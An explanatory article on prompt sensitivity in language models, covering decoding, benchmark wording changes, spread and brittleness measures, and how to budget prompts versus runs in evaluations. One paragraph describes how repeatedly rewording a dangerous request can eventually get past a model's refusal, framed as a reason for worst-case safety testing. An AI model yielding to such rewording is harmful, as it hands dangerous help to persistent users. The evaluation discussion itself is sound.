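# Prompt sensitivity and the reliability of language model results in unfamiliar domains

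## Prompts, generated answers and what counts as a result

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly estimating which piece of text comes next. A prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions that the user does not see. A model can give different answers to two prompts that ask for the same thing, or to the same prompt submitted twice. Prompt sensitivity is how much results change between prompts that ask for the same thing. Prompt engineering is the practice of trying and revising prompts to get better answers without changing the model.

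In a puzzle that spread on social media in February 2026, someone who wants their car washed must decide whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B chose "walk" in nine runs out of ten when the question began "I want to wash my car" and put the car wash 50 meters away. In *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the same model favored "drive" when the question began "I need my car cleaned" and put the car wash 100 meters away. Neither change affects the right answer, but the two tests also recorded the model's answers in different ways, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

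*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording alone by setting a small model to give the same output whenever it received the same input. The model correctly answered "Greek" to a factual question, but it answered "English" to one paraphrase with the same meaning and "film" to another. The researchers had trained a second model to find troublesome paraphrases, so the example shows that rewording a question can change the answer but doesn't show much about how often this happens.

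Such cases raise three questions. If a model answers well only after someone has worked hard on the prompt, is it less robust, meaning that its results get worse under changes that leave the task the same? What does it show when a model solves a problem without hints (anything people provide beyond the task statement that narrows the search), particularly a problem unlike those in its training? And how do wording and the production of text one piece at a time affect the answers to the first two questions?

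### How a model produces an answer

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens correspond roughly to words, but in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "So long and thanks for", the textbook's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The surrounding software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities. If the software picks "all", the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77 as the next token, whereas picking "your" would have the model continue a different sentence.

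A language model also answers questions by repeatedly predicting the next word. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a well-trained model assigns a high probability to "Charles", and after "Charles" it assigns a high probability to "Darwin". It does not look up the fact in a separate step and then phrase it.

Someone still has to decide how to pick from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model's raw score for a token *w* is *z(w)*, then at temperature *T* the probability of that token is

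$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{z(w)/T}}{\sum_{v} e^{z(v)/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all possible tokens *v*. Suppose the four probabilities above hold at *T* = 1 and cover every option. At *T* = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to about 0.58 and that of "that" falls to 0.02. At *T* = 2 they move to about 0.35 and 0.15. As *T* approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Lecture slides from the University of Washington illustrate the extremes with the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France", while unrestricted sampling can produce "accordion Tuesday gravel". A common compromise, nucleus sampling, draws only from the most probable tokens, up to some fixed share of the total probability.

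A run is one complete attempt by a model at one prompt. Sampling explains why runs of the same prompt differ, but it does not explain prompt sensitivity, since Yu and colleagues had switched sampling off when "Greek" became "English".

Many models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The model computes each new token from all the text so far, including this reasoning, so the reasoning can change the probabilities of the final answer. This usually helps. Chris Hay, a scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*, attributed most failures on the puzzle to smaller models and to models with "thinking" switched off. But reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct answer. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints two replies to the question "What is the capital of Greece?" In one, a small model began with "The" and went on to say that the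 capital of Greece is Athens. The other reply began "Okay, so", mentioned Athens early on, went back and forth for several lines, and ended at Thessaloniki.

### What surrounds the question

The sentence a user types is often a small part of the prompt. Developers usually put a system prompt before it to set the model's role and tone. Jurafsky and Martin describe this text as "silently prepended" to the user's. It may be one line telling the model to be a helpful assistant, or it may run to many pages. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) illustrates how much the surrounding text can affect answers to the same question. With a short instruction to reason in a set order, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 runs. With the same instruction inside two long prompts of the kind used in commercial products, it answered correctly in none of 20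 runs for one prompt and six of 20 for the other.

A prompt can also contain worked examples. A few-shot prompt presents a few questions with their answers before the question to be solved, while a zero-shot prompt has no examples. Jurafsky and Martin show a two-shot prompt with two solved multiple-choice questions on computer science and a third left unanswered. The examples seem to help mainly by conveying the task and the format of the answer, rather than by teaching the model the subject. Even examples with wrong answers can improve results. The examples do not change the model's parameters, which are the numbers fixed by training.

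The baseline is the plain prompt, which states the task once in ordinary words, with no tuning. The prompt gain is the best score found by prompt engineering minus the score with the plain prompt. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports an extreme example on the car-wash question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on the bare question, 85% when Jo instructed it to set out the situation, task, action and result, and 100% when Jo also added a role and details about the user and the car. The prompt gain was 100 percentage points, though on one question and with 20 runs for each prompt. Without the reasoning instruction, the details about the user and the car, including where it was parked, raised the score only to 30%.

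Results also depend on the harness, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other agents. Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* describes the usual arrangement, in which software agents consult the model for much of the work but also search the web, run specialized computations and call other services. A success achieved this way should be credited to the model and harness together, because the same model may fail at the task in a plain chat window, and a weaker model may succeed in the same harness.

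### Training data and benchmarks

Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Instruction tuning then trains them on hundreds of thousands of questions and commands paired with suitable responses. An unfamiliar domain is a kind of task that differs from those the model was trained on in content, form or method. Few outsiders know exactly what a model's training text contains, so it is often hard to tell whether a given problem is unfamiliar to it.

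Researchers usually compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions from the humanities, the sciences and other subjects. One weakness of benchmark scores is contamination, which occurs when the training data contain the test's answers or close variants of them. This has probably happened with the car-wash puzzle. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, warned that anyone trying to reproduce the failure would be disappointed, because the puzzle had been discussed on Reddit and models had since learned it. A model that now answers "drive" may therefore be repeating a well-known answer.

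The other weakness, which Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brittlebench*, is that a benchmark normally yields one score from one fixed wording of each question. The obvious remedy is to try several wordings, but this requires some agreement about when two wordings are equivalent. Romanou and colleagues accept a change if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes nothing needed to reach it. This criterion is easy to apply to simple questions. For example, *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* (2025) pairs "What's the capital of France?" with "Which city is France's capital?", which a sound model should clearly treat alike.

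Other pairs are more doubtful. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) rewords an MMLU question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow with synonyms, so that the correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", becomes "Ladder of necessities". The two phrases have much the same dictionary meaning, but only the first is the name of Maslow's theory. A psychology student might hesitate over the second version too, so if a model fails on it, the rewording is arguably part of the reason.

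### A correct answer, a capability and reliability

People use a single good result to support three claims of very different strength: that this answer is correct, that the model can do this at least once, and that the model does this reliably. Wunderlich's test of the car-wash question, written up for the company Opper, shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Wunderlich gave 53 models the same prompt, once each and then ten more times, and required them to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. The models date from early 2026 and newer ones have since overtaken them, but the logic of the example does not depend on their age.

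Sonar, a model from the company Perplexity, correctly chose "drive" in the single run. It explained that walking burns calories, that producing food takes energy, and that walking therefore pollutes more than driving 50 meters. In the ten further runs it gave much the same explanation but chose "walk" every time. With only two permitted answers, random guessing would be right half the time. Saying that a model can do a task should mean that it succeeded in at least one run by something better than luck, and nothing in Sonar's eleven runs supports that.

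GPT-5 also chose "drive" in the single run, and then in seven of the next ten. When it was right, it correctly explained that the car has to be at the car wash. So it could solve the puzzle, but a user who asked once had a fair chance of being told to walk. Five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were right all ten times.

A single failure is just as easy to overinterpret. GLM-4.7 was wrong in the single run but right in six of the next ten. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found models that failed such puzzles could often supply the relevant common sense once the distracting framing was removed. The paper describes the problem as one of elicitation, or getting the model to use knowledge it already has, rather than competence.

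Even a right answer with a sensible reason may be weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues note that a model might choose "drive" because it favors driving in all questions of this form. They suggest testing this by changing the errand. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the answer should switch to "walk". A model that still answers "drive" was probably not responding to the need for the car in the original question.

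A model's capability and its reliability can differ widely. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed, called pass^k, is *p*^*k*. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a software agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time, the same rate as GPT-5 on the car wash. Over three attempts, the agent has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once and a 34.3% chance of succeeding every time. A paper that reports only pass@k can therefore make an inconsistent model look excellent.

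Newer models still show a gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives models three attempts at each analytical task. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% and all three times on 31%.

Which of these figures matters depends on whether anyone can recognize a good attempt. A mathematician who wants a formal proof, which a program can check step by step, can discard 99 failures and keep the one attempt that passes. That proof is correct no matter how the model arrived at it. An airline passenger can't discard a failed attempt in the same way once the agent has rebooked their flight to the wrong city.

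Definitions of "reliability" differ. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reserves the word for consistent performance over time and across repetitions, and treats success under altered conditions separately, as robustness. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make robustness one part of reliability, together with consistency, predictability and safety. Someone deciding whether to depend on a model needs to know how often it gets a kind of task right across repeated runs and the different prompts that users would actually write.

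Even ten right answers out of ten are modest evidence of reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 80% would get the same score about one time in nine. All ten runs also used the same prompt, so they don't measure the spread, which is the gap between the best and worst scores over a stated set of equivalent prompts.

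## How prompt sensitivity is defined and measured

The results of a prompt sensitivity test form a table with one row per question and one column per wording. Suppose a model answers four questions, once in each of four equivalent wordings, and that 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
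| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 9 of 16 |

The simplest summary is the mean over prompts, here 9/16 or about 56%. It estimates how the model would do for someone who picked one of the wordings at random. But a model that scored 56% under every wording would have the same mean, so the mean alone doesn't measure sensitivity.

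The spread does. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, gave the exact formula. If *m(p_i)* is the score under wording *p_i*, then

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i)$$

which is 25 percentage points in the table. Because the spread uses only the two extreme scores, it tends to grow as testers try more wordings. If scores under different wordings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, the expected spread is about 12 points over ten wordings and about 20 over a hundred. Two published spreads are comparable only if they come from similar numbers of wordings, chosen in similar ways.

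"Worst case" can mean the score under the worst single wording, which is 50% in the table. It can also mean the share of questions that the model gets right in every wording, which is 25% because the model misses different questions under different wordings. Either figure can be far below the mean. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews earlier measurements, cites a 2024 test in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt, 45.48 points below its score with its best. In the same test, the larger Llama 2 chat models had higher mean scores than the smaller ones but slightly more variation between prompts.

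Benchmarks exist largely to compare models, so it also matters whether rewording a prompt changes the models' order. Spearman's rank correlation and Kendall's tau compare two rankings and equal 1 when the order is identical. Kendall's W compares many rankings at once, on a scale from 0 to 1. Large score changes don't always affect the ranking, since a rewording that lowers every model's score by five points keeps the order the same. A one-point change can still swap two closely matched models.

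The right measure depends on the decision. A benchmark should report the mean over a stated set of wordings, the spread, and some measure of rank agreement. A product developer who will write one fixed prompt cares mostly about the best prompt, as Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *State of What Art?*, because customers will never see the others. If customers write their own prompts, the developer needs the mean over prompts like theirs and the share of questions the model answers correctly under every rewording.

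A safety evaluator testing whether a model will refuse dangerous requests should score each request by the model's worst response across wordings, because a determined user can keep rewording a request until one version works. This score depends heavily on how many wordings are tested. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of getting past the model's refusal, a test with five wordings would find a failure about 5% of the time, and a user who tried 500 would find one more than 99% of the time.

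### Splitting the variance

None of these measures separates the effect of wording from differences in question difficulty. Romanou and colleagues do this in Brittlebench by splitting the variance in a model's results into variance due to the question and variance due to the prompt.

Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let *p_d* be the share of wordings in which the model gets question *d* right, and let *p̄* be the mean of these shares over all *n* questions. Since *Y* is only ever 0 or 1, its square equals itself, and its variance is *p̄* − *p̄*². Adding and subtracting the mean of *p_d*² gives

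$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_d p_d^2 - \bar{p}^2}_{\text{item part}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_d p_d(1-p_d)}_{\text{prompt part}}$$

The item part is the variance, from question to question, in the share of wordings the model answers correctly. It is large when some questions are easy for the model and others are hard. The prompt part is the average variance across wordings of the same question. A question adds nothing to the prompt part if the model is always right or always wrong, and adds the most if the model is right on half the wordings. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total variance.

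In the table, the shares are 1, 0, 1/2 and 3/4, and their mean is 9/16. The total variance is 9/16 × 7/16 = 63/256. The prompt part is (0 + 0 + 1/4 + 3/16)/4 = 7/64, or 28/256, which leaves 35/256 for the item part. The brittleness score is 28/63, or 4/9.

This score needs careful reading because it depends on how well the model does overall. Suppose a stronger model gets the same four questions right in 4, 4, 4 and 3 wordings. Its total variance is 15/256 and its prompt part is 12/256, so its brittleness is 4/5. It has made only one mistake in sixteen answers, yet by this measure it is nearly twice as brittle as the model that got nine right. Something similar happens with real benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues find that wording accounts for more than half the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They attribute this to saturation, meaning that many models now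 handle the content about equally well and differ mainly in how they are affected by the wording.

The score also doesn't depend on which wordings cause the mistakes. If the model in the table had answered question 3 correctly in wordings A and B, and question 4 in A, B and C, the four wordings would have scored 75%, 75%, 50% and 25%. The spread would double to 50 points, but the brittleness score would still be 4/9. A model can therefore have a high brittleness score even if its benchmark result barely changes when someone rewords the whole test.

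That helps reconcile two findings that look contradictory. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated that wording contributes only 2.7% of the error in a mean MMLU score, with accuracy ranging from 83.9% to 85.3% over four prompts. Messing measured how far the average over 200 questions would shift, and a correct answer lost on one question partly cancels one gained on another. Brittlebench counts every such change, and its prompts were also much rougher than Messing's. Messing's figure is the relevant one for someone reading a leaderboard, but someone asking a single question gets no benefit from the cancelling.

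### The first large measurements

Sclar and colleagues varied only the formatting of prompts. Their program, FormatSpread, changed details such as the capitalization of a label like "Passage", the punctuation after it and the spacing between fields. They tested Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten formats for each task. The median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, was 76 points. The median is a better guide to an ordinary task than the 76 points that later papers often quote, and even the median is large compared with the gaps between neighboring models on many leaderboards.

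Testing every format on every question would be expensive, so FormatSpread tests formats on small batches of questions. After each batch, it updates its estimate of each format's accuracy and concentrates on the formats that still seem likely to be the best or worst. Half its budget goes to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. Using this method, Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats on GPT-3.5 for less than $10 a task on average, and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

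They also checked whether changing the format could reverse which model scored higher. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. In those cases, a researcher who used only one of the formats would have found a significant difference and wrongly concluded that it held across formats.

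Mizrahi and colleagues studied the wording of instructions rather than formatting. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for tasks from two benchmarks. A person then checked the paraphrases and removed the faulty ones, roughly one in ten for the first benchmark and one in six for the second, which left an average of about 240 and 175 per task, respectively. For a third benchmark, they used paraphrases written by people. The study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million answers. On the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, the model rankings produced by different instructions agreed strongly on only two tasks and weakly on ten, where Kendall's W was between 0.27 and 0.54.

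Mizrahi and colleagues' results also show why the choice of measure matters. On one benchmark, models built on LLaMA did about as well as models built on Google's T5 when each model used its best instructions. The LLaMA models did worse on average across all instructions because they did badly on many paraphrases. A developer willing to search for a good prompt would therefore have had little reason to prefer either family, but the T5 models would have been the better choice for an application where users write their own prompts.

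### Brittlebench

Brittlebench is broader and more recent. In the October 2026 version, Romanou and colleagues applied fifteen kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and logic. They sorted the changes into four groups:

- Word-level changes add typing errors, delete small words such as "of", insert spaces, or split and merge words.
- Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or blank lines at both ends of the prompt.
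- Augmentation adds a persona or an emotional appeal, or paraphrases the question at greater length.
- Paraphrasing changes the vocabulary or the sentence structure, or rewrites the question freely.

The main test covered Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. The drops below are in percentage points and are for prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Original score | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Average drop |
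|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

For each group, the table gives the drop from the change that lowered the model's score most, so the last column is an average of four worst cases. Averaged over all fifteen changes, the published drops are about 1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.1 for GPT-5 and 4.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 and the small Llama model therefore lose almost the same number of points on average, although Llama starts from a much lower score. Llama's high average in the table comes mainly from two changes, quotation marks and a persona, and ordinary paraphrases slightly improved its score.

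The changes also differ in how closely they resemble what people type. Paraphrases lowered most of the models' scores by less than two points. Typing errors lowered all eight models' scores by between 4 and 10 points, but by default each word had a 50% chance of receiving an error, a much higher rate than most people's. The padding consisted of five characters at each end. When these were quotation marks, the score of Llama 3.1 8B halved to 21.87%, which is so low that the model may often have failed to answer in the required form.

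These changes rarely made a question unanswerable, though few users would have written the altered versions. Romanou and colleagues had three experts check samples of the four riskiest word-level changes, then had GPT-5 check 2,400 more. GPT-5 found only five cases in which the change had removed something needed for the answer, for instance by breaking up the phrase "greater than".

Wording accounted for about half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. Combining changes usually reduced performance further. On MMLU, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by about 45%, far more than either change alone.

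A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure excludes Claude and GPT-5 and counts any change of order. Among six models, swapping two that are next to each other in the ranking lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.94. Adding spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, so it did little more than swap neighbors, several of which had scored within three points of each other before the change. Padding with blank lines gave a correlation of 0.63. Three separate swaps between neighbors would have lowered it only to 0.83, so the blank lines must have moved some models more than one place.

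Outside multiple choice, the results depended heavily on the task. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.20% to 0.92%. The model was copying split words from the prompt into its code, which then wouldn't run. The drop reflects a real failure to clean up the input, but it has little to do with understanding the problem. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, padding cut the same model's score from 65.05% to 20.47%, while augmentation raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.75% to 65.58%.

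Romanou and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering makes a model less sensitive. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 with and without written reasoning on questions with typing errors, missing small words or extra spaces. These changes lowered accuracy by 2.38 points with reasoning (from 93.02% to 90.64%) and by 2.79 points without it (from 92.00% to 89.21%), so the drop was about 15% smaller with reasoning. The difference is statistically significant because the sample was very large, but it would be hard to notice in practice.

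They suggest that reasoning helps only when the altered prompt hasn't damaged the reasoning itself. To support this, they had GPT-5 grade the reasoning from 0 to 100. The grades were two to three points lower on altered prompts, and reasoning that led to correct answers tended to get higher grades. The link between grades and correct answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the grading prompt included the correct answer, and GPT-5 could have given higher grades to reasoning that was heading towards it.

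The study has some limits that bear on the headline numbers. Each model answered each version of a question once, so if an answer would have changed anyway on a second run, the change counts as an effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the prompt part as an upper bound. With several runs, the variance has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_{P,R}[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}_R[Y \mid D,P])\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D,P}\big[\mathrm{Var}_R(Y \mid D,P)\big]$$

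Here *D* is the question, *P* the wording and *R* the run, and 𝔼 is an average over whatever is in its subscript. The three terms are the effects of question, wording and run. Brittlebench assumes that the effect of the run is close to zero, which is reasonable for open-weight models with sampling switched off but less certain for commercial models accessed through an interface.

GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. It scored 73.97% on the original questions, below the much smaller Qwen3 32B, so its results don't reliably show how GPT-5 performs when people use it normally on hard questions. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's word-level drop was wide, from 4.08 to 17.22 points.

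### Synonyms, syntax and medical questions

Brittlebench found that paraphrasing had a mild effect, but Kostić and colleagues, whose "Ladder of necessities" question appeared earlier, found that synonyms can lower scores substantially. They tested 23 models with sampling switched off. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the questions either by substituting synonyms or by rearranging the grammar, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.72 points and grammatical changes by 1.64. On SQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a passage of text, the losses were closer, at 3.38 and 2.72. On AMEGA, a test of free-form clinical answers marked out of 50, they were 1.25 and 0.54.

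Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on an abstract grasp of language. They may be right, but questions damaged by rewording could produce much the same pattern. If synonyms had made a fixed share of MMLU questions unanswerable, every model that knew the answers would lose a similar number of points. The stronger models did lose similar amounts, with GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B each dropping 9.3 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash 8.8. In Brittlebench, where human raters gave about 98% of the paraphrases a score of four or five out of five, changing the vocabulary lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by only 0.83 points on average over six benchmarks. Just one of the six was MMLU, so the comparison isn't exact, but a gap this large suggests that the quality of the rewording accounts for some of the loss.

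MMLU scores fell the most, but the order of the 23 models hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.98 after synonym substitution. On SQuAD and AMEGA, the scores fell less but the order changed more, with tau values of 0.93 and 0.89.

Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more points on MMLU and fewer on the other two tests. The MMLU result is partly because the smallest models' scores had little room to fall. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing would give, and lost 0.9 points.

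The evidence is more limited in medicine, where a changed answer could harm a patient. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three biomedical models on 100 medical exam questions from MedMCQA, in their original form and with lexical or syntactic changes. GPT-3.5's score for similarity to a reference answer fell from 92.14 to 89.11 with lexical changes and to 87.22 with syntactic ones. Its share of valid responses fell from 99.23% to 96.12% and 94.20%, respectively.

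Neither number is a rate of correct diagnoses. Alkaeed states that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95%, but the detailed results contain no accuracy column, and those percentages resemble the rates of valid responses. Alkaeed also acknowledges that similarity scores can miss a "not" that reverses the meaning of a sentence. One of the study's example substitutions replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope". In one worrying case from the study, reordering the prompt led a model to change a correct diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to pulmonary edema. A hospital would need to know how often this happens with a current model, which the study can't show.

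### Measurements on newer models

Recent models still change their answers when the wording changes, although the size of the effect varies greatly with the task. Yu and colleagues used a second model that had learned to write paraphrases, and its paraphrases turned 9.82% of GPT-5's correct answers on one dataset into wrong ones. With five paraphrases of each question, at least one produced a wrong answer 25.31% of the time. If each paraphrase had failed independently, that figure would have been about 40%, so the failures cluster on particular questions. On two other sets of questions, the worst-of-five figures were 13.33% and 11.94%. Because Yu and colleagues were looking for paraphrases that cause errors, these numbers are closer to a safety evaluator's worst case than to an average user's experience.

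*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with simulated keyboard errors, and its results were less favorable to reasoning than Brittlebench's. With clean prompts, the model was about as accurate in thinking mode as in standard mode, but the errors lowered its thinking-mode accuracy by an average of 14.7 points, the largest drop of any frontier setup in the test. The test used only 100 items, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, since reasoning reduced the loss for Claude Opus 4.5 by just 0.41 points, the two results together give little reason to expect longer reasoning to eliminate sensitivity to typing errors.

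Some of the best controlled figures concern models acting as judges, which grade other models' answers. *MAWILE* (2026) measured how often a judge reversed its verdict after an item was reworded without changing its meaning. It also measured how often the judge did so when it saw an identical item again, a control that Brittlebench lacks. On a set of search-based answers, Gemma 3 4B reversed 13.8–16.0% of its verdicts after rewording and 0.3–0.4% on repetition, so the change in wording must have caused nearly all of the reversals after rewording.

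The same work shows why robustness should not be inferred from accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most accurate of the three judges, followed by GPT-5.6 Luna and the small Gemma model. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, the order for robustness was reversed. Gemma changed 2.4–2.8% of its verdicts after rewording, GPT-5.6 Luna 5.7–6.0% and DeepSeek 11.7–12.2%. On two other tasks, DeepSeek was the most robust and Gemma the least.

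Some tests have also found no clear effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models to choose whether to attend first to a living subject or an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 of these prompts, and two judges rejected any version that changed the meaning or constraints, or that hardly changed the wording. On the 262 that remained, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in how often they put the living subject first. The filtering makes this a fairer test of equivalent wordings than most, but it measured how often models made one choice overall, so individual answers might have changed in both directions without changing the overall rate.

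*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge a system that turns questions into database queries. Over five versions of the judging prompt, agreement with human labels ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper calls the judge "prompt-stable" because the confidence intervals overlap. This claim is too strong, because the intervals were wide with 234 items and overlapping intervals can hide a real difference. The judge saw the same items under every prompt, so comparing its verdicts item by item would have been a more sensitive test.

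General progress does not seem to have removed the problem either. Rabanser and colleagues scored 15 models on twelve measures of reliability and found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly. Their results date from February 2026, and labs have released much stronger models since.

### More wordings or more runs

An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose between repeating one prompt and trying others. Suppose the questions are fixed and each run is one pass through all of them. Let σ_P be the standard deviation of the score between prompts and σ_R the standard deviation between runs of the same prompt. With *V* wordings and *R* runs of each, the standard error of the mean score is

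$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{VR}}$$

If scores have a standard deviation of σ_P = 4 points across prompts and σ_R = 3 points across runs of the same prompt, ten runs of one prompt give a mean score with a standard error of √(16 + 0.9), or about 4.1 points. Ten prompts run once each use the same number of runs but reduce the standard error to √(1.6 + 0.9), or about 1.6 points. Repeating one prompt averages out only the variation between runs, so even a million runs would leave a standard error of about 4 points. Adding new prompts averages out the variation between prompts as well.

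This assumes that the evaluator wants to know about equivalent prompts in general. A company that will use a single fixed prompt has no uncertainty about the wording, so ten runs of that prompt give it a standard error of 3/√10, about 0.9 points.

Some repetition is still useful, because otherwise run-to-run variation can look like prompt sensitivity. With σ_R = 3, the expected spread over ten prompts run once each would be about 9 points even if wording had no effect on the model's results. Running each prompt twice would lower the standard error slightly, to 1.4 points, and let the evaluator estimate σ_R and subtract its effect.

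*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated data to examine a similar trade-off for models that grade language learners' writing. Repeated runs of one prompt on one model agreed at 0.91–0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the reliability of the same grades was only 0.74 when the calculation allowed for other acceptable prompts and models. Using five runs raised it to 0.78, using four prompts once each raised it to 0.84, and using two prompts on each of two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the effect sizes in advance, so the example illustrates the method and isn't evidence about any real model.

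Messing's real data on MMLU support the general point, but extra money was best spent on adding questions first, and wordings only when the questions ran out. This is because differences between questions contributed about 80% of the error in the mean score. A plan that spent its budget on running everything three times instead had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error. Where models act as judges, the choice of judge can matter more than the questions or the wordings. On a safety benchmark, Messing attributed 43.8% of the variance to the panel of judges and less than 0.5% to the overall effect of the judging prompt's wording.

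More data can make a result more misleading. Messing calculated the usual 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and a single prompt, using comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. With 2,000 comparisons, these intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around a figure that differed slightly from the value for all judges and prompts taken together.

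Repeated runs help more on some tasks than on others. For one code benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations between 0.59 and 0.95, depending on the model. This is the share of the variance that comes from differences between problems, which repeated runs can't reduce. At 0.95, unlimited repetition would remove only 5% of the variance in the average score, and at 0.59 it would remove 41%. Variation between runs matters more in open-ended work than in multiple choice. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that 10.56–33.70% of the variance on a creativity test arose between runs of the same prompt on the same model. If two prompts are compared using one response each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

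Two models being compared should answer the same questions in the same wordings. The evaluator can then compare their results question by question, which removes much of the variation due to question difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that this pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than comparing two separate averages would. Evaluators should also decide whether their claim is about these particular questions or all questions of the kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommend using explicit statistical models to estimate this kind of uncertainty and show where it comes from.

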